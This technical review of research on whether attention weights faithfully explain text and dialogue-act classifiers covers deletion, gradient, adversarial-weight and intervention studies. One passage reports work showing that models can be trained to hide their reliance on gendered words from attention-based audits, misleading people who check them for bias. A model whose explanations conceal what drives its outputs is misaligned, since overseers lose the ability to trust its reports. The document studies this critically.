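An attention weight applies to a hidden state, which may contain information from other turns. Suppose a recurrent network carries so much from the question into the hidden state of "Yeah" that the margin of "Yeah" becomes +2 instead of −1. The total is then 0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.2. Setting the question's attention weight to zero and rescaling the others lowers the total only to 1.6, and the label stays "yes-answer" with a probability of 0.83. Deleting the question from the input and rerunning the whole network returns the margin of "Yeah"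 to −1, and the probability falls to 0.31 as before. The two results differ because part of the question's contribution reached the output through the weight on "Yeah".

Tutek and Šnajder studied this mixing in classifiers that run a recurrent network over the words of a single text in both directions and then apply attention. They passed each word's hidden state through the last layer on its own, to see what the classifier would predict if that word had all the weight. On news articles, the average probability of the predicted class was 0.89. Most hidden states already contained enough information to predict the class, so the prediction depended little on which words received the weight.

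They then added a penalty during training that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. The average probability on the news articles fell to 0.62, while the classifier's F1 fell by less than a point. The predictions also depended more on the attention weights. On film reviews, randomly reordering the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points (from 88.3) for the ordinary classifier and by 43.3 points (from 87.1) for the one trained with the penalty.

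Extra recurrent layers had the opposite effect. On newsgroup posts, reordering the weights lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 14.1 points with one layer, 5.6 with two and 0 with three, though Tutek and Šnajder call their results on layers far from conclusive. They also suspect, from individual sentences, that information spreads across hidden states only when the classifier is confident. If so, the weights would be least informative about confident predictions, which they are supposed to identify.

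Tutek and Šnajder call weights faithful if they are higher for the words a human reader would consider relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder's experiments are better evidence that the weights affect the output than that they identify the right words. Information can mix across turns just as it can across words, as in the classifiers of Bothe and colleagues.

### The size of the vector

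Even if each hidden state represented only its own turn, the weight would be just one factor in the turn's share of the margin. With $w$ for the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, the share is

$$a_i m_i = a_i\,\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert h_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $w$ and $h_i$. A large attention weight on a short vector adds little, and so does one on a vector at nearly a right angle to $w$.

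Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured vector lengths in the transformer BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Each head transforms an input vector before weighting it, so they measured the transformed vectors. Within a head, the lengths typically varied from about 0.78 to 1.22 times their average.

The lengths mattered most for the separator, the marker between two passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that commas, full stops and the separator received very large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for these tokens were short and often became shorter as the weight grew. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. The large weights on the separator therefore added little information, and the head may have placed weight there when there was no relevant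 information to collect.

BERT also reduced the influence of common words through the lengths of their vectors rather than their attention weights. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but 0.06 with its attention weight. Adding up BERT's attention weights over each turn could therefore overstate the influence of turns full of punctuation, separators or words like "yeah".

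Kobayashi and colleagues used a vector's length to measure how much it adds to the output of one attention head. The length doesn't measure the vector's contribution to the label, because it leaves out what later layers do with that output. A long vector can favour the predicted class, oppose it or have no effect on it.

### Weights have no sign

An attention weight cannot be negative, unlike the cosine in the formula, which is negative for "Yeah" in the invented example. A reader who sees 0.60 next to a turn therefore cannot tell whether the turn supported or opposed the label.

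Liu and colleagues designed a test to measure how often this misleads. They remove the part of the input with the largest absolute weight in an explanation and measure how the probability of the originally predicted class changes. If the weight is positive, the probability should fall, so they count a rise as a violation. The invented example would be a violation, because removing "Yeah" raises the probability of "yes-answer" from 0.80 to 0.99.

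The test covered nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The tasks included sentiment, topic and paraphrase classification, and answering questions about images. The models were recurrent or convolutional networks with a simple attention step, plus two transformers for the image questions.

| Explanation method | Violations, simpler attention models (%) | Violations, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
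| Random weights | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weights | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |

The attention weights in the simpler models did better than random ones but were still misleading in nearly a third of cases, while those in the transformers were hardly better than random. The transformer result may not hold for a transformer that labels dialogue acts, because Liu and colleagues took the weights from the last layer and both transformers combine text with images. The simpler models are closer to an attention step over turns, although they spread their weights over words or image regions.

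Multiplying the attention weight by vector length helped only a little, since lengths have no sign either. Multiplying it by the gradient of the output with respect to the weight helped much more. To find out why, Liu and colleagues tested the sign of the gradient alone. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, this reduced violations from 31 per cent to 16 per cent, while the full gradient reduced them to 2 per cent. They also found that the usual measures of faithfulness, such as the correlation between weights and the size of deletion effects, hardly differed between violations and other cases. Attention may therefore correlate highly with importance even when some turns worked against the label.

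### Combining heads and layers

Lopardo and colleagues note that the most common ways to combine a transformer's heads are to average their weights or to take the largest. Suppose one head gives three turns weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The averages are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the first turn ranks highest. The maxima are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so the second turn ranks highest and the weights no longer sum to one.

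Neither method accounts for what the heads do with the turns. Each head transforms the vectors differently, and the last layer can treat one head's output as evidence for a label and another's as evidence against it. Having several layers adds another problem, because each position in a later layer already combines information from many positions in earlier layers. Attention rollout is meant to trace the weights back through the layers by combining them linearly. In Liu and colleagues' tests on transformers, it still had violations in 43.4 per cent of cases. The best method, which combined attention with gradients across all layers, had violations in 21.2 per cent.

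### Two kinds of explanation for the same model

If the model is simple enough, one can compare the explanations without relying on experiments. Lopardo and colleagues did this for a text classifier with one layer of several attention heads and a linear readout. They derived an exact formula for its gradient and an approximate one for LIME, which repeatedly removes random sets of words, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. Gradients and LIME are both post-hoc methods, meaning that they explain a model after training without being part of it.

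For a classifier with one head, the gradient with respect to the vector of word $t$ contains two terms. In one, the attention weight multiplies the parameters that lead from the word to the output. The other describes how a change in the word shifts attention between it and the rest of the text. They correspond to the two terms of gradient times input in the invented example. LIME's coefficient for a word that occurs once is approximately

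$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_t m_t - a'_t m'_t\right)$$

where $m_t$ is what the word's vector adds to the output at full weight, and $a'_t$ and $m'_t$ are the weight and the value of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position when it removes words.

Both formulas contain weight × value, so the explanations should correlate somewhat with the attention weights in a model this simple. But the last layer affects both post-hoc explanations and is not part of the attention weights. If the last layer cancels a word's vector, so that $m_t = 0$, the term containing its attention weight disappears from LIME's formula, however large the weight is. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can give more useful insights than the attention weights alone.

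The formulas hold for one layer without further nonlinear steps. The one for LIME also requires a long text, and a five-turn conversation is too short. The paper does not treat the post-hoc methods as the truth either. For one sentiment prediction, several of these methods all gave "questionable" high significance, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive label. The combined attention weights ranked "popular" first instead.

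### Why one score per turn is not enough

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that, apart from trivial cases, transformers cannot compute their output as a sum of signed scores, one per turn. Attention weights therefore cannot simply be replaced with such scores.

The proof considers texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect". In an additive model, each repetition would add the same amount to the evidence for a positive review. But an attention step takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector, no matter how many there are. So the output for one "perfect" is the same as for ten, after any number of layers.

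The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to each word, so Leemann and colleagues also trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial data. They drew texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a fixed score and generated each text's label from the sum of its scores. The transformers' outputs barely changed as the word "perfect" was repeated, regardless of the number of layers. Plain feed-forward networks learned the additive pattern with some error.

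The same reasoning applies to attention over turns if the classifier encodes each turn separately. If a listener says "uh-huh" three times in a row, the classifier would produce three identical vectors. A recurrent network below the attention step could produce a different vector for each "uh-huh", because it has processed more of the conversation each time.

Leemann and colleagues instead propose giving each word two scores, a value and an importance. The value is the output the word would produce alone, and the importance determines, through a softmax, how much that value counts relative to those of the other words. The invented example has the same form, with the margins as values and the attention scores as importances. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from real texts, this model predicted the new outputs with up to 70 per cent less error than the next-best method.

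The two scores also captured different information. Across three models trained on film reviews, the values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with a simple measure of how strongly each word indicates a positive or negative review, compared with 0.34 for the importances. On restaurant reviews, the importances were slightly better at predicting which words people had marked as relevant, with an average AUROC of 0.724 against 0.716 for the values. A score that resembles attention can therefore agree with human readers about which words are relevant while carrying much less information about whether those words favor a positive or negative review.

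A single score per word can still be good enough for ranking. When Leemann and colleagues deleted words in order of importance, SHAP, an additive method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, did as well on average as their own method. The proof rules out scores that add up to the right output for every conversation, but it doesn't rule out a useful list of the turns that mattered most.

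### When a weight does give a contribution

An attention weight equals a turn's contribution, up to a known factor, in one case. The classifier must encode each turn separately, use a single attention step with one head, and have a linear readout. The contribution must also mean the amount of the output that would disappear if the turn's vector became zero and all the weights stayed the same. The contribution is then exactly $a_i m_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight and $m_i$ is a factor that a developer can easily compute by passing the turn's hidden state through the last layer on its own. Tutek and Šnajder use the same decomposition for words, but their hidden states mix information across positions, so it gives the share of a position and not of the word itself.

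The weights alone are enough only if the margins they multiply are equal, but if the margins are equal for all turns, the weights don't affect the total. In a more useful case, every relevant turn has the same margin, say 4, and every other turn has a margin of zero. The total is then 4 times the weight on the relevant turns. The probability is 0.97 when those turns receive 0.9 of the weight and 0.88 when they receive 0.5. Attention then works as people who interpret the weights expect, but they still have to know which turns are relevant, since the others also receive weight.

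Bothe and colleagues' classifier does not meet these conditions because it mixes the turns before the attention step and applies a nonlinear function after it. Removing the recurrent network below the attention step would meet the first condition, but doing so lowered the accuracy of Ortega and Vu's classifier by 1.4 percentage points. A developer who accepts a loss of that size and keeps the readout linear can print each turn's weight × margin next to its weight.

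## Experiments on attention as explanation

Three papers from 2019 started the debate over whether attention weights explain predictions. They mainly tested recurrent networks with a simple attention step, a design that transformers have since replaced in most text classification. The results are mostly of historical interest for large language models, but they apply more directly to conversation classifiers with a single attention step over turns, such as the one by Bothe and colleagues.

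### Comparing weights with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on seven two-class text datasets, two sets of question-answering tasks and SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main model ran an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, over the words in both directions and applied attention to the hidden states. For comparison, they trained a feedforward network in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

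For every text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient size and by how much deleting the word changed the output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation, and 0.40 means 70 per cent of the pairs are in the same order.

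| Dataset | Weights and gradients, recurrent | Weights and gradients, feedforward | Weights and deletion, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
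| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The ranges give the averages for the different classes. In the recurrent networks, the attention weights agreed only modestly with either measure. In the feedforward networks, they agreed much more closely. The feedforward networks classified texts about as accurately as the recurrent ones but were markedly worse at answering questions.

Part of the feedforward networks' advantage was expected, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, and in a network this simple that makes the gradient for a word proportional to its weight. But deleting a word lets the weights change, and the average tau for deletion was still about 0.375 higher for the feedforward networks. This supports their suspicion that the recurrent network causes much of the disagreement by mixing information between words.

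Tau can be fairly high even when the input with the largest weight is not the most important one. In the invented example, deleting the yes-no question changes the probability of "yes-answer" by 0.49, and removing "Yeah" from the weighted sum changes it by only 0.19, but "Yeah" has the larger attention weight. Both turns still have more weight and a larger effect than each of the three older turns, so six of the seven untied pairs are in the right order, and tau is (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71. The measures in this experiment also have no sign, so they cannot show that "Yeah" counted against the label.

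The opposite problem arises in long texts, which contain many irrelevant words. The ranking of these words is more or less arbitrary, which lowers tau even if the weights correctly identify the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that, despite the same irrelevant words, gradients and deletion effects agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with attention on nearly every dataset, by more than 0.2 on average. They leave open whether attention might agree strongly with the other two measures on the few highest-ranked words.

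### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance, which with two classes is the change in the probability of either class.

In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out in the attention weights, and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights so that they fell on other words changed this output by a median of only 0.006, even though someone looking at the original weights would probably have concluded that "waste" was largely responsible for the prediction.

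The researchers also plotted the change in output after shuffling against the largest attention weight in each text. In every dataset they show, many texts have a large maximum weight but almost no change in output. If concentrated weights showed that a classifier had found decisive evidence, shuffling should have changed the output most in these texts. The result fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that, in a recurrent classifier, most hidden states are each enough to predict the class.

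The exception was the task of identifying diabetes from patients' hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records indicate the disease with high precision, so the prediction fails when those words lose their weight. In a conversation, a yes-no question before "Yeah" might be a similarly strong indicator, provided its information stays mainly in its own hidden state.

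Changes in probability likely understate the effect of shuffling on confident predictions. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6 between the two classes, and a change of 0.006 moves that margin by roughly 0.5 or 0.9, depending on its direction. This shift of 10 to 20 per cent is modest, but larger than the change in probability suggests. The test is therefore least sensitive for the classifier's most confident predictions, which is a weakness for research on confidence.

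Next, the researchers searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the output almost unchanged. They allowed the probability to move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i \ln\frac{b_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{a_i + b_i}{2}$$

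The divergence is 0 for identical lists and about 0.69 for lists that place their weight on entirely different positions.

The invented example has such an alternative. Suppose an analyst gives 0.825 of the weight to one older turn, 0.175 to the question and none to "Yeah" or the other two turns. The total is 0.175 × 8 = 1.4, so the probability of "yes-answer" is still 0.80. The divergence from the original weights is 0.45, and the largest weight is now on a turn that favours neither act.

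Jain and Wallace found alternative weights close to the maximum divergence for many of the texts. Such alternatives were somewhat harder to find for texts with one very large weight, but the trend was weak, and every dataset contained texts with highly concentrated weights and a very different alternative. Diabetes predictions were again an exception. The search shows that the original weights were often unnecessary for the output, but it doesn't show that the trained network could have produced the alternatives.

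### How many weights must go before the prediction changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words the information in those states came from. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again.

Their main model was a hierarchical attention network, which applies attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They tested only the attention over sentences. The texts were questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, and the average length in each dataset ranged from 4.3 to 16.2 sentences. Of the models in the three 2019 papers, this one is the most similar to a classifier with attention over turns, because each text has only a short list of weights.

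Serrano and Smith first tested whether removing the sentence with the largest weight had a larger effect than removing a random one. It nearly always did, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often nearly the same. The difference in effects became clearly larger only when one sentence had a very high weight. This gives some support to reading extreme concentration of attention as a sign that a hidden state matters.

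In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removing the highest-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the predicted class. In another 8 to 12 per cent, only removing the highest-weighted sentence changed it. The researchers suggest that several sentences often carry enough evidence for the same class. If so, deleting one at a time can underestimate the influence of each, as with the five turns of equal margin described earlier.

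To avoid this problem, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the prediction changed. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. If a ranking puts the most important items first, the prediction should change after few removals.

In the invented example, the gradient order and the weight × gradient order both start with the question, which has the largest margin, and removing it immediately changes the label to "backchannel". Removing "Yeah", the first turn in the attention order, raises the probability of "yes-answer" to 0.99. Once the question is also removed, only turns with a margin of zero remain, so the two labels are tied.

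The results were similar across the datasets. Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the prediction sooner than removing them at random, but removing them in gradient order worked better in most models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder. In ten of the 16 models with these encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

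The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because they have a sign and measure the effect on the same prediction that the test tries to change. Serrano and Smith do not treat the gradient order as the correct ranking. Their argument only requires that a smaller set of hidden states supported the decision than the set found by following the attention order. They conclude that attention weights are a noisy predictor of importance.

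The number of removals needed to change a prediction also depended on the encoder. When attention was over words instead of sentences, a convolutional model, which mixes each word only with its near neighbours, needed far fewer removals than a recurrent one. Models with no encoder needed fewer still, and for them the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. However, random removal also changed their predictions more easily, so part of the improvement comes from less stable decisions.

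Leaving out the encoder reduced accuracy. In the hierarchical models, accuracy fell from 74.6 to 73.1 per cent on Yahoo Answers and from 56.9 to 51.2 per cent on Amazon reviews. As with Ortega and Vu's classifier, the versions with attention weights that are easier to interpret were less accurate.

### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with gradients and deletion effects. They objected to the alternative weights because Jain and Wallace had set these without changing the network that computes attention. A trained network computes each weight from a hidden state, using parameters it learned together with all its others. Giving 0.825 of the weight to an older turn in the invented example would require changing the scoring function, which would also affect the weights in other conversations.

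The search also had a lot of freedom. The average IMDB review in the experiments has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one probability, and it could start over for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed four checks, which they ran on recurrent classifiers.

**Equal weights.** They trained the same network with all attention weights fixed at equal values. If this version performs as well as the original, the learned weights contribute little to performance, and there is no reason to expect them to explain the predictions. On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 by less than a point, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so the researchers excluded both from later tests. The drop on SST was also small, at 0.9 points, but they kept the dataset as a borderline case. F1 fell by 2.3 points on IMDB, 3.9 on distinguishing acute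 from chronic anaemia, and 6.9 on the diabetes task.

This weakens the original evidence from news. It also raises doubt about conversations, because Ortega and Vu gained only 0.7 percentage points by adding attention to a recurrent network over turns. That comparison is not identical, but it suggests that anyone interpreting weights over turns should first check whether equal weights would perform as well.

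**Random seeds.** They trained the network eight times from different starting values to measure how much the attention weights vary between ordinary runs. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied a lot for hospital records of patients without diabetes, so finding adversarial weights for one of these records is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation. The variation is still a problem, because if two equally accurate classifiers trained on the same data highlight different parts of a text, a reader cannot treat either set of highlights as a property of the text.

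One experiment tested whether the attention weights contain useful information by passing them to a simpler network, which processes each word separately and uses the supplied weights to combine the results.

**Adversarially trained weights.** They trained a complete network, with one set of parameters for all the texts, to reproduce the original predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. The table below gives the F1 scores from this check and the previous one, and for learned and equal weights.

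| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent | Trained to differ | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the normal recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
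| Word by word | From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word network did better with weights from the normal recurrent network than with weights it learned itself. The gain was small on SST and large on diabetes. Attention weights therefore tend to be higher on words that are useful for the task, even for a different model. This doesn't show that the original network relied on those words. Some of the gain may also come from information about context, because the recurrent network processed the whole text before assigning the weights.

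The results from the adversarial networks considerably support Jain and Wallace's argument. The average divergence from the normal attention weights was between 0.58 and 0.65 for the adversarial networks in the table, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for networks trained only to match the original predictions. A network trained to diverge more strongly on IMDB reached 0.691, almost the maximum, and still had an F1 of 0.888, which is higher than with equal weights. On diabetes, however, performance fell as the weights diverged further.

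Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that such networks exist and that their results should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. But changing the attention weights altered the predictions more when one network had to handle all the texts than when the earlier method searched for new weights for each text separately. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier method put all the weight on an arbitrary word, while the adversarial network still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

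They put more emphasis on the results of passing the adversarial weights to the word-by-word network. On IMDB, the adversarial network had an F1 of 0.905, but the word-by-word network reached only 0.700 with the adversarial weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. The researchers take this as evidence that normal attention had learned something about the words that the adversarial weights had lost.

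That is a good reason to think normally trained weights are not arbitrary. However, the adversarial network predicted just as well while giving high weights to unhelpful words, presumably because its hidden states contained information from the helpful ones. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a classifier's weights identify the inputs it relied on. The anaemia weights worked equally well in both networks, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the small number of informative words in those records and to less extreme changes in the weights.

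### Saliency methods instead of attention

After this exchange, Bastings and Filippova questioned whether attention was worth defending. They observed that participants in the debate usually assumed an explanation was for a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered most for a prediction. They saw no compelling reason to use attention weights for that purpose, because saliency methods, such as gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and deletion, were designed for it. These methods generally trace an input's effect through to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in between.

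Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since gradients also take little compute and are easy to program. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would react to a small change in an input. Gradient times input measures saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to the output. Both become very small for confident predictions if they are computed from the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the margin, and that factor is 0.16 at a probability of 0.80 but 0.002 at 0.998.

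Integrated gradients reduces this problem. The analyst chooses a neutral input, such as vectors of zeros, moves from it to the actual input in small steps, and averages the gradients along the way. The average includes points where the output was still changing, so an important turn can get a high score even if the final probability is close to one.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency has limits. Deletion can create unfamiliar inputs, some saliency methods are unreliable, and a list of separate scores cannot describe how inputs work together. For example, neither "Yeah" nor the question before it shows on its own that the speaker is answering. Attention may also suit other purposes. Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which people completed a task faster with attention weights that the researchers had trained to match human explanations.

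### Making attention more faithful

In 2021, Chrysostomou and Aletras, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried to change the classifier so that its attention would be easier to interpret. They added a learned score $s_i$ for each word in the vocabulary, which stays the same in every context, and computed the mixture as

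$$v = \sum_i a_i s_i h_i$$

The score was meant to let the word itself, and not only its context, influence how much the word counts. They tested three versions of the score with five encoders on five datasets, and classification performance stayed about the same. The table compares ordinary attention with the simplest version for one of the two attention functions, with results averaged over encoders and datasets.

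| Ranking of words | Top word changes the prediction, ordinary → with word scores (%) | Share of words removed before the prediction changes, ordinary → with word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4 → 7.3 | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 8.2 → 10.2 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7 → 14.0 | 0.32 → 0.17 |

A good ranking has a high number in the middle column and a low one in the last. The word scores clearly improved both rankings that use gradients. For the ranking that uses only attention weights, they reduced the number of removals needed to change the prediction, but removing the top word became slightly less likely to change it. The method therefore offers little help to someone who reads only the weights.

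Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that ordinary attention weights worked better when the encoder mixed less information between words. When they removed words by attention weight, they had to remove 41 per cent on average with the word-by-word encoder, 56 per cent with an LSTM and 59 per cent with BERT. The BERT result suggests that adding an attention step on top of a transformer does not restore a clear link between weights and inputs.

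Weight × gradient on networks with word scores also needed fewer removals than three standard saliency methods on ordinary networks in 40 of 50 comparisons. But these comparisons changed both the network and the explanation method, and the saliency methods improved in most cases when the researchers applied them to networks with word scores.

The method would need some adaptation for conversations. A word such as "yeah" occurs thousands of times and can have its own learned score, but most longer turns occur only once. A classifier would have to compute each turn's score from its wording, without using the neighbouring turns.

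### Results depend on the task and the network

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the debate and found that researchers had often drawn their conclusions from one or two tasks, using different networks and measures. Much of the work classified single texts, and the review does not list dialogue act classification among the tasks.

One of the studies they discuss, by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), separates tasks with a single text from tasks with two, such as translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With a single text, attention worked like gates that scale the hidden states, and changing the weights made little difference. With two texts, changing the weights lowered performance significantly, and the weights appeared to match other measures of importance. The correlations that Jain and Wallace report do not show such a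 clear division. They were about as high on the sentence pairs in SNLI as on single film reviews, and lower on questions about news articles.

Conversation classifiers can fall on either side of this distinction. Bothe and colleagues compute each turn's score from its own hidden state, as in a single-text classifier. A classifier could instead score each earlier turn by comparing it with the current one, so that the same question gets a different score before "Yeah" than before "Oh, good for you". If the distinction holds, the weights in the second kind of classifier should matter more to its predictions, but that is an inference from other tasks.

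It is also unclear which method attention should be compared against. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among all six. A low correlation between attention and another method therefore doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The deletion tests are stronger evidence in this respect because they measure the effect on the output.

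Even weights that look sensible can mislead people who audit a classifier. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can train models to assign little attention to words such as gendered pronouns while still using those words to make predictions. The resulting weights led people to believe that biased models were unbiased.

### Intervening on transformers, 2025 and 2026

Research on transformers has shifted from inspecting attention weights to changing parts of the network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers set the output of one attention head to zero, or replace it with its average over a dataset, and measure how much performance falls. They use attention patterns to form hypotheses about what a head does and test them with the intervention.

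Some experiments also use heads to steer a model. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who identified heads that specialise in colour in an image-and-text model. When they reversed the contribution of those heads, the model's descriptions left out colours. This result is much stronger evidence about what the heads do than a picture of their attention weights.

Interventions also have problems. Removing a head can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, other heads may compensate for the missing one, and a single head may serve several unrelated purposes. If removing a head makes a classifier worse at recognising yes-answers, the head matters for that label, but to find which turn of the conversation it used in a particular case, an analyst would have to block the head's attention to one turn at a time.

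*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were told to avoid, and its results illustrate how little averaged attention can reveal. In the group of cases with the most failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 whether the model failed or succeeded. The averages cover all heads, so they could hide differences in individual heads.

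Other recent work measures how well faster methods approximate the results of deletion. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation on BERT models that classify film reviews. One version also passes relevance back through the calculation of the attention weights. The other treats the weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the vectors they multiply, much like weight × margin in the invented example.

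The version with fixed weights agreed better with the effects of deleting words, especially in the middle and later layers. One possible reason is that when all the scores are equal, the softmax gives every position the same weight, so relevance passed through it spreads evenly over inputs that may have had no effect. A different error occurs when the scores are large and nearly equal. The weights look evenly spread, but removing one input can still change the output a great deal, which a method based on small changes will miss.

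You and colleagues also show that relevance can depend on the order of a calculation. Multiplying 2, 3 and 4 gives 24 whichever pair is multiplied first. But if each multiplication splits the relevance equally between its two factors, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12 when 2 and 3 are multiplied first, and 12, 6 and 6 when 3 and 4 are multiplied first. Deletion does not have this problem, because setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in both cases.

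The ranking of the two versions reversed on another common test, in which researchers remove or restore words in order of importance and track the output. The version that includes the attention calculation did better on this test. So even in 2025, two accepted tests of explanations could give different results about which method was more faithful.

Researchers approximate deletion mainly because it takes a lot of computation for long inputs, such as a review of several hundred words. A classifier that uses the current turn and four earlier ones needs only four extra runs, one with each earlier turn deleted, so its developer can usually measure the effects directly.

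## What focused attention does and does not mean

The argument's second premise is that concentrated weights show the classifier has found clear evidence. Testing this first requires reducing each list of weights to a single number.

### Measures of concentration

The simplest choice is the largest weight. It is easy to read off a chart, but it ignores how the other turns share the rest. The entropy takes every weight into account:

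$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

This is the entropy defined earlier, but with natural logarithms instead of base 2, so the invented example's 1.59 bits become 1.10 nats and the maximum for $n$ turns becomes $\ln n$.

Because the upper limit grows with the number of turns, a long conversation can have a higher entropy than a short one even if its weights are less uniform. Dividing the entropy by $\ln n$ gives the normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1. Meister, Lazov and colleagues normalise their entropies this way in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). The perplexity, $\exp(H)$, expresses the spread as a number of turns, because $n$ equal weights have a perplexity of $n$. The invented example has a perplexity of 3.0, so its weights are as spread out as three equal weights.

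| Attention weights | Largest weight | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and four of 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| 0.60, 0.25 and three of 0.05 (invented example) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 3.0 |
| Five of 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.50 and four of 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Two of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |

When the largest attention weight is 0.50, the weights are equal in a two-turn conversation but uneven in a five-turn one. Raw entropy would still be lower for the two-turn conversation, making it look more focused, and only normalised entropy shows that its weights are equal.

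### When concentration raises the probability

None of these measures depends on which turn has the weight or on what that turn contributes. With a linear readout and two classes, the probability depends on the total $M = \sum_i a_i m_i$, so the same concentration can occur with very different probabilities.

| Attention weights | Margins | Total | Normalised entropy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
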